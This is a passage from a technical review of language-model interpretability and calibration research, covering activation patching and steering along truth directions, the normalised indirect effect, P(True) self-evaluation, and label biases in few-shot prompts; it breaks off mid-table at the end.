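However, the search tried only different numbers of examples and a few random draws of them, and did not vary the wording, the cue or the spelling of the labels. The result therefore applies to this kind of prompt on LLaMA-2 models, and a different layout could have ranked the statements better.

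### Finding the activations that affect the answer

Marks and Tegmark had to find where the model might represent truth before they could intervene on it. They used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another and measures the effect on the output.

The prompt in "The Geometry of Truth" has two labeled examples, a true statement that Tokyo is in Japan and a false statement that Hanoi is in Poland. It ends with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". A second version replaces "Chicago" with "Toronto", which makes the last statement true.

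A transformer holds a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that list. Marks and Tegmark ran the model on the Toronto prompt and stored the list at every token after every layer. They then ran the Chicago prompt many times, each time replacing the list at one token and layer with the stored one and letting the rest of the run continue as usual. If the score moved strongly towards TRUE, that token and layer mattered to the answer.

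The swaps can only have an effect from the city name onwards. These models process text from left to right, so the activations for the two examples are identical in both runs.

In LLaMA-2-13B, the influential activations fell into three groups:

- Those at the city name probably represent Chicago or Toronto itself.
- Those at the end of the statement, over its last word and the full stop, come after the model has read the whole statement. Marks and Tegmark suspected that they represent whether it is true.
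- Those at the end of the prompt hold the answer. Converting them directly into next-token predictions gives "true", "True" and "TRUE" as the top tokens.

LLaMA-2-7B also stored information about the statement at the full stop. LLaMA-2-70B did so for statements about cities but not for statements about Spanish words, so the pattern depends on the model and the subject.

Patching shows that something stored at the end of the statement affects the answer, but not what it is. A swap copies everything at that position, which may include the fact that the city is Toronto. A later part of the model could then use that fact to work out whether the statement is true.

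*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect measured by activation patching includes interaction effects as well as the effect that passes through the patched component. A strong result from patching activations at the full stop therefore can't be credited to those activations alone.

Marks and Tegmark scored these swaps by the probability difference, P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), in the December 2023 version of the paper and by the log-odds score, log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE), in the August 2024 version.

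The choice between log-odds and probability difference matters most when the model starts out confident, because probabilities near 0 or 1 change little even when the log-odds change a lot. If swapping an activation weakens a confident FALSE without overturning it, the log-odds score shows the effect, while the probability difference barely changes. The log-odds score is therefore useful in a search for influential activations, because a single swap may have only part of the full effect.

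### The normalised indirect effect

Marks and Tegmark next tested whether their probes had found directions that the model uses. A linear probe corresponds to a direction in activation space. If the model represents truth along that direction, shifting the activations of a false statement along it should make the model treat the statement as true.

*The Geometry of Truth* tested its interventions on the Spanish–English statements, using probes trained on other datasets. The prompt gave two labeled examples, one claiming that "fruta" means "goat" (FALSE) and the other that "carne" means "meat" (TRUE), followed by the test statement and the cue "This statement is:". Adding the probe's vector to all the influential activations at the end of the test statement was meant to make the statement seem true, and subtracting the vector was meant to make it seem false.

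The size of the effect depends on how well the model could tell the statements apart to begin with. To allow for this, Marks and Tegmark report a normalised indirect effect (NIE). PD+ is the average probability difference for true statements and PD− the average for false ones, both without any intervention. The formulas are:

```
false to true:  NIE = (new PD− − PD−) / (PD+ − PD−)
true to false:  NIE = (new PD+ − PD+) / (PD− − PD+)
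```

An NIE of 0 means the intervention did not change the average score. An NIE of 1 means that false statements now score as high as true statements do without the intervention, or that true statements now score as low as false ones do.

Suppose PD+ is 0.6 and PD− is −0.4, so the natural gap between true and false statements is 1.0. If adding the vector raises the average for false statements from −0.4 to 0.37, the NIE is 0.77 / 1.0 = 0.77, which means the intervention has closed 77 percent of the gap. In the other direction, lowering the average for true statements from 0.6 to −0.3 gives an NIE of 0.90.

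The abbreviation NIE can cause confusion, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues use it for "natural indirect effect", a term from causal inference for the effect that activation patching estimates. The name does not imply division by a natural gap.

Researchers can also calculate a normalised effect from logits. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) studies a task in which a model must choose the correct one of two names to complete a sentence. It reports how much of the original logit difference between the names a patch removes, with 0 percent meaning no change. It argues that this measure reflects the success of a patch better than a count of changed answers. Marks and Tegmark kept probability differences for the NIE even after changing the score for patching.

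### How far the probes' directions moved the answer

The size of the effect depended heavily on how Marks and Tegmark trained the probe. A mass-mean probe takes as its direction the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. Logistic regression fits the direction that best separates the two groups. The table gives the NIEs for both.

| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
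|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | .13 | .19 | .55 | .99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | .77 | .90 | .58 | .89 |
| Cities and negated cities | Logistic regression | .33 | .52 | .61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negated cities | Mass-mean | .85 | .97 | .81 | .95 |
| Larger than | Logistic regression | .28 | .27 | .61 | .96 |
| Larger than | Mass-mean | .71 | .79 | .67 | 1.01 |
| Larger and smaller than | Logistic regression | .07 | .13 | .54 | 1.02 |
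| Larger and smaller than | Mass-mean | .26 | .53 | .66 | 1.03 |
| Likely text | Logistic regression | .05 | .08 | .18 | .46 |
| Likely text | Mass-mean | .70 | .54 | .68 | .27 |

With probes trained on cities, the mass-mean direction closed .77 and .90 of the gap in LLaMA-2-13B, while the logistic regression direction closed .13 and .19. The different kinds of probe classified the Spanish–English statements about equally well, so a direction can separate true statements from false ones well and still have little influence on the model's answer.

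Marks and Tegmark attribute the difference to a second feature that partly overlaps with truth. Logistic regression tilts its direction to avoid interference from this feature, which improves classification but moves the direction away from that of truth. Taking the difference between the averages does not introduce this tilt.

The logistic regression vectors' shorter length may also explain some of the gap. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it would move the average false statement to the average true one, as measured by the probe. This gives the full difference between the two averages for a mass-mean probe, but only the part along the probe's direction for any other linear probe. That part is shorter than the full difference unless the two directions coincide. If they are 80 degrees apart, it is only 17 percent as long.

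The December 2023 version describes an experiment that would reduce this problem. Marks and Tegmark changed the activations in one layer at a time, tried several multiples of each vector, and kept the multiple with the largest effect. When a vector needed a larger multiple, they took it as a sign that the probe's direction was further from the model's own direction.

The two probes' effects were closer in LLaMA-2-70B, and logistic regression trained on cities had a larger effect from true to false than the mass-mean direction did (.99 against .89). Across both models and the four true/false training sets, the mass-mean direction had the largest effect in 14 of 16 comparisons. These comparisons include a third kind of probe, trained without labels, which the table omits.

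The results for likely text are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that a large NIE identifies a truth direction. The mass-mean direction from nonfactual text had NIEs of .70 and .54 in LLaMA-2-13B, even though probes trained on that text were worse than chance on some true/false datasets. Marks and Tegmark suggest that it worked because truth and probability have a correlation of .95 in the Spanish–English statements, and list the result among their open questions. Repeating the intervention on the negated Spanish–English statements, where the correlation is −.89, would help to show whether a direction changes the model's truth judgment or its estimate of how likely the text is.

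The sum of the two NIEs for the same direction is a further check. It exceeds 1 only if false statements, after the push towards true, score higher than true statements after the push towards false. If an intervention gave every statement the same score, the sum would be exactly 1. This could happen if the intervention damaged the model so much that it stopped answering TRUE or FALSE. If PD+ was 0.6 and PD− was −0.4 before the intervention, such damage would give NIEs of 0.4 and 0.6, which look like substantial effects.

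The sum is 1.67 for the mass-mean direction from the cities dataset in LLaMA-2-13B, so the intervention clearly reversed the order of true and false statements. For the direction from likely text, the sum is 1.24 in LLaMA-2-13B but only 0.95 in LLaMA-2-70B.

### Values above 1

Several NIEs for LLaMA-2-70B are slightly above 1. These values are valid because an intervention can shift the model's output by more than the natural gap between true and false statements. If PD+ is 0.6 and PD− is −0.4, an NIE of 1.03 from true to false means that the intervention moved true statements from 0.6 to −0.43, so the model labeled them FALSE slightly more confidently, on average, than it labeled real false statements.

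A truth direction that works just as the model's own representation does should bring the NIE close to 1. A much higher NIE isn't necessarily better evidence, because it may mean that the vector was too long or that it produced activations no real statement would produce. The model's reaction to such activations may reveal little about how it normally works.

A small natural gap can also produce a large NIE. If PD+ is 0.1 and PD− is −0.1, raising the probability difference for false statements to 0.3 gives an NIE of 2, whereas the same change of 0.4 would give an NIE of only 0.4 in the earlier example. The results table lists the NIEs but not the probability differences used to calculate them. Since few-shot prompting was a weak classifier, it would help to know how wide the natural gap was.

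### Label bias and saturation in a change score

A constant bias towards one label can make the model's verdicts wrong without affecting the change in score after an intervention. If a prompt adds the same amount to every score, that amount cancels when the researcher subtracts the score before the intervention from the score after it. It also cancels in the difference between the scores of true and false statements. The cancellation is exact only on a scale where the bias is constant. A bias that multiplies the odds by a fixed factor is constant in log-odds but not in probability.

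In a made-up example, the labels TRUE and FALSE have all the probability between them. Without bias, a false statement has a log-odds score of −2 and a true one has a score of 2. An intervention raises the false statement's score by 3, which closes three quarters of the gap. The prompt then adds a bias of 3 towards either FALSE or TRUE.

| Bias | False statement before | False statement after | True statement | Verdict on the false statement | Share of log-odds gap closed | NIE |
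|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 towards FALSE | −5 | −2 | −1 | Stays FALSE | .75 | .43 |
| None | −2 | 1 | 2 | FALSE to TRUE | .75 | .80 |
| 3 towards TRUE | 1 | 4 | 5 | Stays TRUE | .75 | .96 |

The intervention has the same effect on the log-odds score in all three rows, but it changes the verdict only in the middle one. The NIE is nonzero in every row, which makes it more informative than the verdict, but it more than doubles from the first row to the last. This happens because the probability difference saturates near −1 and 1, where large changes in log-odds barely move it.

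Saturation may also explain part of an asymmetry in the LLaMA-2-70B results. Directions from the true/false datasets had larger effects from true to false (.89 to 1.03) than from false to true (.54 to .81). Equal shifts in log-odds would produce this pattern if the prompt biased the model towards FALSE. In the first row of the table, the NIE from false to true is .43, but subtracting 3 from the true statement's log-odds would give an NIE of .96 from true to false.

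A bias toward one answer can't be the whole explanation, because the mass-mean direction from likely text had the opposite asymmetry (.68 and .27) with the same model and prompt. Reporting PD+ and PD−, or also calculating the NIE from log-odds, would help separate bias from a real difference between the two directions.

Even on the log-odds scale, which is better than raw probability, the average effect of an intervention can depend on which statements a researcher includes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) measures the log-probability difference between a correct and an incorrect answer while pushing a model along truth directions. The push had very little effect where the model initially favoured the incorrect answer, and much more where it strongly favoured the correct one. Saturation of probabilities can't explain this difference, because the measure was already logarithmic.

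Other researchers have counted changed verdicts instead. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) steers Mistral, Qwen, SmolLM and LLaMA models along mass-mean directions and checks whether the text they generate switches between "True" and "False". At the best layer and strength, almost all answers switched, except with Qwen. This shows that the intervention can change what a model writes. Counting switches is less suitable for comparing directions, because a model that leans towards one label needs a stronger push to switch to the other, and pushing further after the switch doesn't change the count. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore consider yes-or-no measures better for confirming a result than for exploring.

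The changes can be large in newer models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) uses a prompt with two true and two false examples in random order and tests Llama-3.1-8B on the claim that Paris is in China. The instruction-tuned model answered FALSE with a probability that rounds to 1.00. After an intervention with a truth direction taken from the base model, it answered TRUE with a probability of 0.94, the same as with its own direction. If the two labels held all the probability, the log-odds score rose by roughly 8 or more. The exact rise is unknown because odds of 200 to 1 and a million to 1 both round to a probability of 1.00.

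Later researchers dispute how far a truth direction found on one kind of statement applies to others. Marks and Tegmark measured the NIE only on Spanish–English translations, so it isn't enough on its own to settle the question.

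## P(True): asking a model whether a proposed answer is true

P(True) is the probability that a language model gives to "True" when a prompt shows it a question with a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true. The prompts described so far ask about freestanding statements instead. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They tested base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. The largest model's probabilities were close to the share of answers that were right, and they often distinguished its own right answers from its wrong ones. On newer instruction-tuned models, P(True) usually still ranks right answers above wrong ones, but the probabilities are mostly poorly calibrated.

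### The prompt and its lettered options

The layout looks like this, with an invented question:

```
Question: Which planet has the shortest year?
Proposed Answer: Venus
Is the proposed answer:
 (A) True
 (B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

The researcher compares the probabilities the model assigns to "(A)" and "(B)" as the next part of the text. In a few-shot version, the prompt starts with solved examples in the same format, each ending with the correct letter.

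Lettered options require the model to connect each letter to the word beside it, whereas bare labels only require it to continue with TRUE or FALSE. But the lettered prompt lists every permitted answer, so the model should put less probability on synonyms such as "correct". Kadavath and colleagues found that, on ordinary multiple-choice questions, their models were better calibrated when they saw lettered options and replied with a letter than when they had to write the answer out. A written answer can take several forms, such as "Washington" and "George Washington", which split the probability between them.

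The gain should be smaller for TRUE and FALSE, which are usually single tokens anyway. Letters can also introduce a bias. True is option (A) in all the True/False prompts that Kadavath and colleagues print, so a bias towards the letter A would look like a bias towards True. Swapping the options in half of the prompts would separate the two biases.

Many later researchers use the bare words "True" and "False". *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) compares the highest logit among the spellings of "True" with the highest among those of "False". This method can miss a label that comes later in the reply, as with GLM-4.5V's answer box, so *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026) also tests a version that searches the reply for the True or False token.

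### True/False versions of existing questions

Kadavath and colleagues first tried multiple-choice questions in which "none of the above" replaced the last option. Accuracy and confidence calibration both fell. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and putting 20 examples in the prompt did not help.

They then made True/False items from the multiple-choice questions in BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks. Each question yielded two items, one with the correct answer and one with a randomly chosen wrong answer, so half of the proposed answers were true. The largest model was well calibrated on these items except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. Accuracy and calibration both improved with model size.

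These results are much better than OPT-6.7B's near-chance accuracy on Azaria and Mitchell's statements, but the two experiments used different models, prompts and facts, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

### Judging the model's own answers

In the main experiment, Kadavath and colleagues sampled answers from a model and then asked the same model whether an answer was true. They used trivia questions (TriviaQA), missing words in passages (Lambada), arithmetic, math word problems (GSM8K) and short programming tasks (HumanEval). They sampled at a temperature of 1, so the model picked each token at random according to its unmodified probabilities.

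Three versions of the prompt differed in their examples and in whether they showed other answers to the same question:

| Version | Solved examples | Sampled answers shown |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6, the same for every task | Only the one to judge |
| With comparison | 6, the same for every task | 5, including the one to judge |
| 20-shot with comparison | 20, from the task being tested | 5, including the one to judge |

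Kadavath and colleagues call the first two versions "zero-shot", although both contain six handwritten examples, three ending in True and three in False. The researchers used the first examples they tried and didn't tune them.

With these fixed examples, the 52-billion-parameter model's scores noticeably separated right answers from wrong ones, but the scores were unreliable. Many were close to 50 percent, and on arithmetic almost all were above 50 percent, including those for wrong answers.

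The 20-shot version had the best Brier score on every task. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent gives 0.25. The score improves with both better ranking and better calibration.

Showing the other sampled answers helped most on tasks with short answers. If the model writes "Thomas Jefferson" in four of five attempts and "James Monroe" in one, the repetition is some evidence for Jefferson. Long programs rarely match word for word, so a list of them provides less of this evidence. On the programming tasks and word problems, the fixed examples seemed to work better than 20 examples for picking out correct answers.

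*Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) supports keeping the final judgment separate from the comparison. In the paper, models chose the best of several samples, and the score from that choice was usually a worse guide to which answers were right than a separate judgment of the chosen answer.

Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right more often than the model's answers overall, and this gap widened as models grew. Kadavath and colleagues conclude that models improved faster at judging answers than at producing them. The small models' calibration scores are harder to interpret, because these models got nearly every programming task and word problem wrong. A model that is almost always wrong can look well calibrated by giving every answer a score near 0.

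### Why more examples helped calibration more than ranking

Kadavath and colleagues found that adding examples mainly improved confidence calibration and improved AUROC less. In an invented case that shows how this can happen, two prompts give different scores to thirty answers, which fall into three groups of ten.

| Group | Right answers | P(True), first prompt | P(True), second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
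| Weak | 1 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Middling | 5 of 10 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Strong | 9 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| **Expected calibration error** | | **0.25** | **0** |
| **AUROC** | | **0.86** | **0.86** |

Both prompts rank the groups in the same order, so their AUROC is the same, but only the second prompt's scores match the share of right answers. If a third prompt gave 0.60 to every right answer and 0.55 to every wrong one, AUROC would rise to 1, but the calibration error would be 0.475.

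A likely reason for the finding is that examples from the tested task show the model how often answers to such questions are right. If 6 of 20 examples end in True, a score near 0.3 is a sensible starting point for the next answer. This information can shift all the scores together without helping the model tell right answers from wrong ones. However, the 20-shot prompt differed from the fixed prompt in both the number and the source of its examples, so the gain may not have come from the number alone.

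### Why models find their own answers plausible

A sampled answer is one to which the model assigns a fairly high probability. If the model has wrongly learned that Venus has the shortest year, the same mistake can lead it to answer "Venus" and then to call that answer true. A wrong option written by someone else doesn't come from the model's own errors, so it is often easier for the model to reject.

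Kadavath and colleagues tested this by having models of each size judge answers from models of every other size. Answers from smaller models were easier for every model to judge. This fits the explanation, but smaller models may also make cruder mistakes that any judge would notice.

In these experiments, the base models' prompts did not explicitly mark who had written an answer. Chat models' prompts use a chat template, a fixed format that marks which text came from the user and which from the model. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used this template to separate an answer's authorship from its content, showing six instruction-tuned models the same answer either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message.

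On MMLU questions, P(True) averaged 15.8 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. In a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the difference was 7.6 points. The researchers presented each question's four options in turn, so many of these "own" answers were ones the model would not have chosen. The increase must therefore come from where the answer appeared.

The scores were also inconsistent with each other. Only one of the four options can be right, so their probabilities should add up to 100 percent. The totals averaged 198 to 315 percent for answers presented as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence, and 135 to 243 percent for answers presented as the user's.

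### Human feedback and repair by temperature

Kadavath and colleagues also looked briefly at models they had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for replies that people prefer. These models were badly calibrated. RLHF tends to concentrate probability on whatever earned the most reward, which pushes scores towards 0 and 1.

Raising the temperature largely fixed this on three evaluations. The researcher divides every logit by a number T before applying the softmax, which also divides the log-odds score by T. Kadavath and colleagues used T = 2.5 throughout. This reduces a log-odds score of 5 to 2, which lowers the normalised score from 0.993 to 0.881. The order of the normalised scores stays the same, so their AUROC doesn't change.

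Adjusting the temperature can make extreme scores more moderate, but it doesn't correct a bias towards one label. Dividing a positive log-odds score by 2.5 leaves it positive, so every answer scored above 0.5 stays above 0.5. Kadavath and colleagues warn that heavier reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that temperature can't fix. They tested self-evaluation only with base models, so they did not show that adjusting the temperature works when an RLHF model judges its own answers.

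### Calibration after instruction tuning

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared P(True) in base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models. The table gives the expected calibration error on MMLU, where lower is better. The last two columns use the chat template.

| Model | Base | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, model's answer | Tuned, user's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.191 | 0.280 | 0.233 | 0.161 |
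| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.027 | 0.074 | 0.113 | 0.022 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.164 | 0.227 | 0.214 | 0.212 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.133 | 0.234 | 0.194 | 0.149 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.021 | 0.578 | 0.655 | 0.403 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.318 | 0.192 |
| Average | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 | 0.190 |

Instruction tuning made calibration worse in all six models, and most of the increase in error appeared even without the chat template. Presenting the answer as the user's removed about half of the average increase. Much of the increase comes from Gemma 3 4B. Without that model, the average error roughly doubles, from 0.111 in the base models to 0.214 in tuned models judging answers presented as their own, whereas across all six models it roughly triples.

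The base version of Gemma 3 4B was well calibrated, but its scores carried almost no information about which option was right. Its Brier score was 0.188, and always answering 25 percent would give 0.1875, since one option in four is right. After tuning, the model's error was 0.655, which is possible only if wrong options received an average score above 0.5. Adjusting the temperature alone can't fully correct that.

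Tuning harms calibration less consistently when confidence is measured in other ways. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight pairs of base and tuned models on sorting user requests into categories. The tuned model was worse calibrated in five pairs and better in three. For Qwen2.5-7B, tuning reduced the calibration error from 0.173 to 0.066. The study estimated confidence from free-text answers, so it doesn't directly contradict the P(True) results, but it suggests that the harm depends on the model and the task.

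P(True) is better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones than at estimating how likely an answer is to be correct. Yeom and colleagues tested ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and averaged the results over six languages. Mean AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.82 on three sets of questions, but mean calibration error was between 0.27 and 0.37. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for GPT-4o, with an AUROC of 0.73 and a calibration error of 0.30.

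### Reasoning models and harder questions

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Xia and colleagues compared P(True) in reasoning models and ordinary instruction-tuned models on four sets of short factual questions.

| Questions | Error, instruction-tuned | Error, reasoning | AUROC, instruction-tuned | AUROC, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
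| SciQ | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| TriviaQA | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| PopQA | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The reasoning models ranked answers at least as well, but their calibration was worse on three of the four sets. The two groups contain different models, so reasoning training may not be the cause. Xia and colleagues also point out that short factual questions require little reasoning.

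*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* measured the probabilities of answer letters in multiple-choice questions and found that the results differed by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning and then gave it nearly all the probability. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options and stayed about as well calibrated as base models, or better.

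The training reward may explain part of such differences. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that training models to reason with a reward only for correct answers made their calibration substantially worse on new kinds of tasks. Adding a reward for accurate confidence improved calibration. These models stated their confidence in writing, so the experiment doesn't show whether P(True) would improve too.

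Reading P(True) straight after the prompt also prevents a reasoning model from reasoning about the proposed answer first. Phalod (2026) read P(True) this way in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, a small model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, had an AUROC of 0.494 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 0.886 on a set of school science questions but only 0.667 on TruthfulQA. Misconceptions make self-evaluation hard because a model that has learned one is likely both to give it as an answer and to judge it true.

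P(True) can also fail on questions that involve no misconception. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), P(True) had an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.61 for three models answering questions about tables. For Google's Gemini, P(True) scored 0.507, while the confidence the model stated when asked scored 0.812. The weak P(True) result therefore doesn't mean Gemini lacked usable information about its errors.

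### Judging the answer or the difficulty of the question

A model could get a good AUROC without judging the proposed answer, by giving high scores to easy questions and low scores to hard ones. Xia and colleagues simulated a score that depended only on each question's difficulty. It had an AUROC of 0.83 and a calibration error of 0.01, better than most real P(True) results.

Kadavath and colleagues trained models to produce a score of this kind, called P(IK) for "I know", which predicts from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. After training on trivia, their largest model had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions, but only 0.606 on filling in missing words in passages.

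To check whether scores respond to the answer, Xia and colleagues sampled several answers to each question. They measured how much more the scores differed between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. This measure was 0 for P(IK), which is computed from the question alone. For P(True), it was 0.23 when the two answers were both right or both wrong, and 0.35 when one was right and the other wrong. P(True) therefore responds to the proposed answer, and more strongly when the change affects whether the answer is correct.

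## Label bias: leaning towards one answer whatever the statement

Label bias is a tendency to favour one answer whatever the statement. It can make a model appear unable to tell true statements from false ones, even when the model generally gives TRUE a higher probability for the true ones. Much of what researchers know about its causes comes from experiments on GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

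### Three biases in GPT-3

In 2021, Zhao and colleagues had a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 label sentences from film reviews as Positive or Negative after seeing four labeled examples. They drew ten sets of examples and tried every order of each set. Reordering the same four examples could raise accuracy from 54.3 to 93.4 percent. In a prompt with one example of each label, swapping their order cut accuracy from 88.5 to 51.3 percent.

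The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was steadier on film reviews and averaged 93.6 percent accuracy with four examples. But at deciding whether one sentence follows from another, which is closer to a TRUE/FALSE task, it averaged only 58.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 11.9 points across sets of examples.

Zhao and colleagues traced the instability to three biases. Majority-label bias is the model's tendency to predict the label that is most common among the examples. A similar bias appeared in LAMA, a test of factual recall in which the model completes sentences such as "Obama was born in". The small GPT-3 repeated one of the four answers in the prompt 50.2 percent of the time, although one of those four was the correct answer only 24.7 percent of the time. A TRUE/FALSE prompt therefore needs equal numbers of each label. The imbalance is most extreme with a single example,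 and going from no examples to one often lowered GPT-3's accuracy because the model kept repeating that example's label.

Recency bias makes a model favour the labels nearest the end of the prompt. Two Positive examples followed by two Negative ones made GPT-3 strongly prefer Negative. This bias can outweigh a majority of the other label. When three Positive examples were followed by one Negative, almost 90 percent of the predictions were Negative. Using equal numbers of TRUE and FALSE examples is therefore not enough to prevent label bias. Two TRUE and two FALSE labels can come in six orders, and averaging a statement's log-odds score over all six puts each label in each position equally often.

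Common-token bias is a model's tendency to predict words that are frequent in its training text. In a test where 14 topics were equally common, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the topics, how often GPT-3 chose a word had a correlation of 0.67 with the word's frequency on the web. If "true" is the more frequent word, the model may favour TRUE even with no examples in the prompt, and balancing or reordering the examples will not remove that bias.

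Together, the three biases usually shifted all of the model's probabilities in the same direction. With one film-review prompt, the model often gave negative reviews a probability above 0.5 for Positive and so misclassified them. Raising the threshold to 0.68 would have given 94 percent accuracy, so the model could tell positive reviews from negative ones.

### An explanation based on attention

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, propose a mechanism for the first two biases. It involves attention heads, the components of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1.

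Yu and Ananiadou studied Llama-7B and GPT-J on five sentence-classification tasks. They used the meaningless labels "foo" and "bar" so that the models had to learn the labels from the examples. In each model, they found six heads that promoted "foo" and six that promoted "bar", about 1 percent of all heads. Disabling the six heads for the correct label cut accuracy from 87.6 to 24.4 percent on average.

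In their account, early layers collect the content of each example at its label token and the content of the test sentence at the last token. The twelve heads then compare the last token with each label token. The more similar the two are, the more weight the label gets, and the more the head raises that label's probability. Three TRUE examples would get more total weight than one FALSE example, which produces majority-label bias. The comparison also includes position information, which gives later labels extra weight and produces recency bias.

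To test the first claim, Yu and Ananiadou removed one of the two "foo" examples. The total weight on "foo" fell and the weight on "bar" rose. This is weak evidence, because the weights must add up to 1, so removing an example almost guarantees such a change. The test of recency was more demanding. Moving the "foo" examples from the end of the prompt to the beginning reduced their weight, and removing positional information from the heads shifted weight back from later labels to earlier ones. Some difference between the two orders remained, which Yu and Ananiadou attribute to earlier layers.

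They also used the account to reduce the biases. Boosting the under-represented label cut the accuracy changes caused by unbalanced examples by 29 percent in Llama-7B and 15 percent in GPT-J. Removing the positional information cut the variation in accuracy between example orders by 23 percent in Llama-7B and 11 percent in GPT-J. Most of both biases remained, so either the account is incomplete or the fixes were too crude. The account also doesn't explain common-token bias, which exists before the model sees any examples.

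### Unbalanced examples in newer models

Majority-label bias can still be extreme in recent base models. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six models with up to 8 billion parameters, mainly on labeling short descriptions "dog" or "cat". When all eight examples had the label "cat", five models got at most 1 percent of the dog descriptions right and the sixth got 12 percent. Qwen3-8B scored 86 percent with balanced examples, 42 percent with seven "cat" labels out of eight, and 0 percent with all eight. These figures leave out the cat descriptions, which a model that always answers "cat" gets right.

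The middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B contained the information needed for the right answer. When Liu converted their activations directly into predictions, the correct label scored higher almost every time, even with eight "cat" examples, but later layers reversed the order.

Instruction-tuned models showed the same effect with plain-text prompts, although a chat template reduced it in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Larger size and instruction tuning seem to reduce the effect when the imbalance is milder. In a test from the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which covers a family of open multilingual models, larger and instruction-tuned models followed the majority label less when given unbalanced sets of four film-review examples.

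### "No" as a default answer

Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, measured the bias with a method close to few-shot TRUE/FALSE prompting. They prompted 12 open models from the Falcon3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families with an instruction and two solved examples, then compared the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No" on question sets where each answer was correct half the time. The models leaned moderately towards "No", though larger and instruction-tuned models usually leaned less.

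The table gives results in percent for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The "favoured label" columns show the share of answers that used the label the model gave more often, which would be 50 percent without bias.

| Questions | Base, accuracy | Base, favoured label | Tuned, accuracy | Tuned, favoured label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 74.2 | 70.3 | 78.8 | 65.9 |
| Reading comprehension | 59.0 | 91.0 | 86.6 | 63.1 |
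| Properties of things | 79.0 | 68.5 | 86.3 | 53.6 |
| Everyday situations | 65.9 | 80.5 | 75.0 | 62.2 |

Models may lean towards "No" partly because they lack relevant knowledge. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, sorted questions by whether a model had the right knowledge, the wrong knowledge or none. They asked each question twice, once as a yes-or-no question and once as a choice between two options with the same meanings. The four instruction-tuned models they tested, including GPT-4o, preferred the negative answer more when it was worded as "No" than when it was worded as the equivalent option. The difference was largest when the model had no relevant knowledge.

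The model may therefore answer FALSE to an obscure statement only because it has no information about the statement. This kind of bias is also harder to remove, because its size depends on how much information the model has about each statement.

### Agreement and disagreement in three languages

People who answer surveys tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, an effect called acquiescence. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested whether language models do the same. Braun phrased each of 7,595 questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish in five ways, then gave the resulting 37,975 variations to five instruction-tuned models.

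The neutral phrasing offered two named options, such as "Valid" and "Void". The other four asked for a yes or no: "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", and two versions of the second question that began with "Don't you agree" and "Do you disagree". In English, switching from the neutral phrasing to the plain yes/no question raised the number of answers against the claim by 31 to 203 percent, depending on the model. This is the opposite of human acquiescence. There was no consistent pattern in German or Polish.

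Braun concludes that in English the models lean towards the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement, but the counts below seem to fit a different reading. Each of the three columns shows how many answers accept the claim, out of 3,394 English questions. A consistent model would have the same number in all three.

| Model | Neutral: first option | Plain question: "yes" | "Do you disagree?": "no" |
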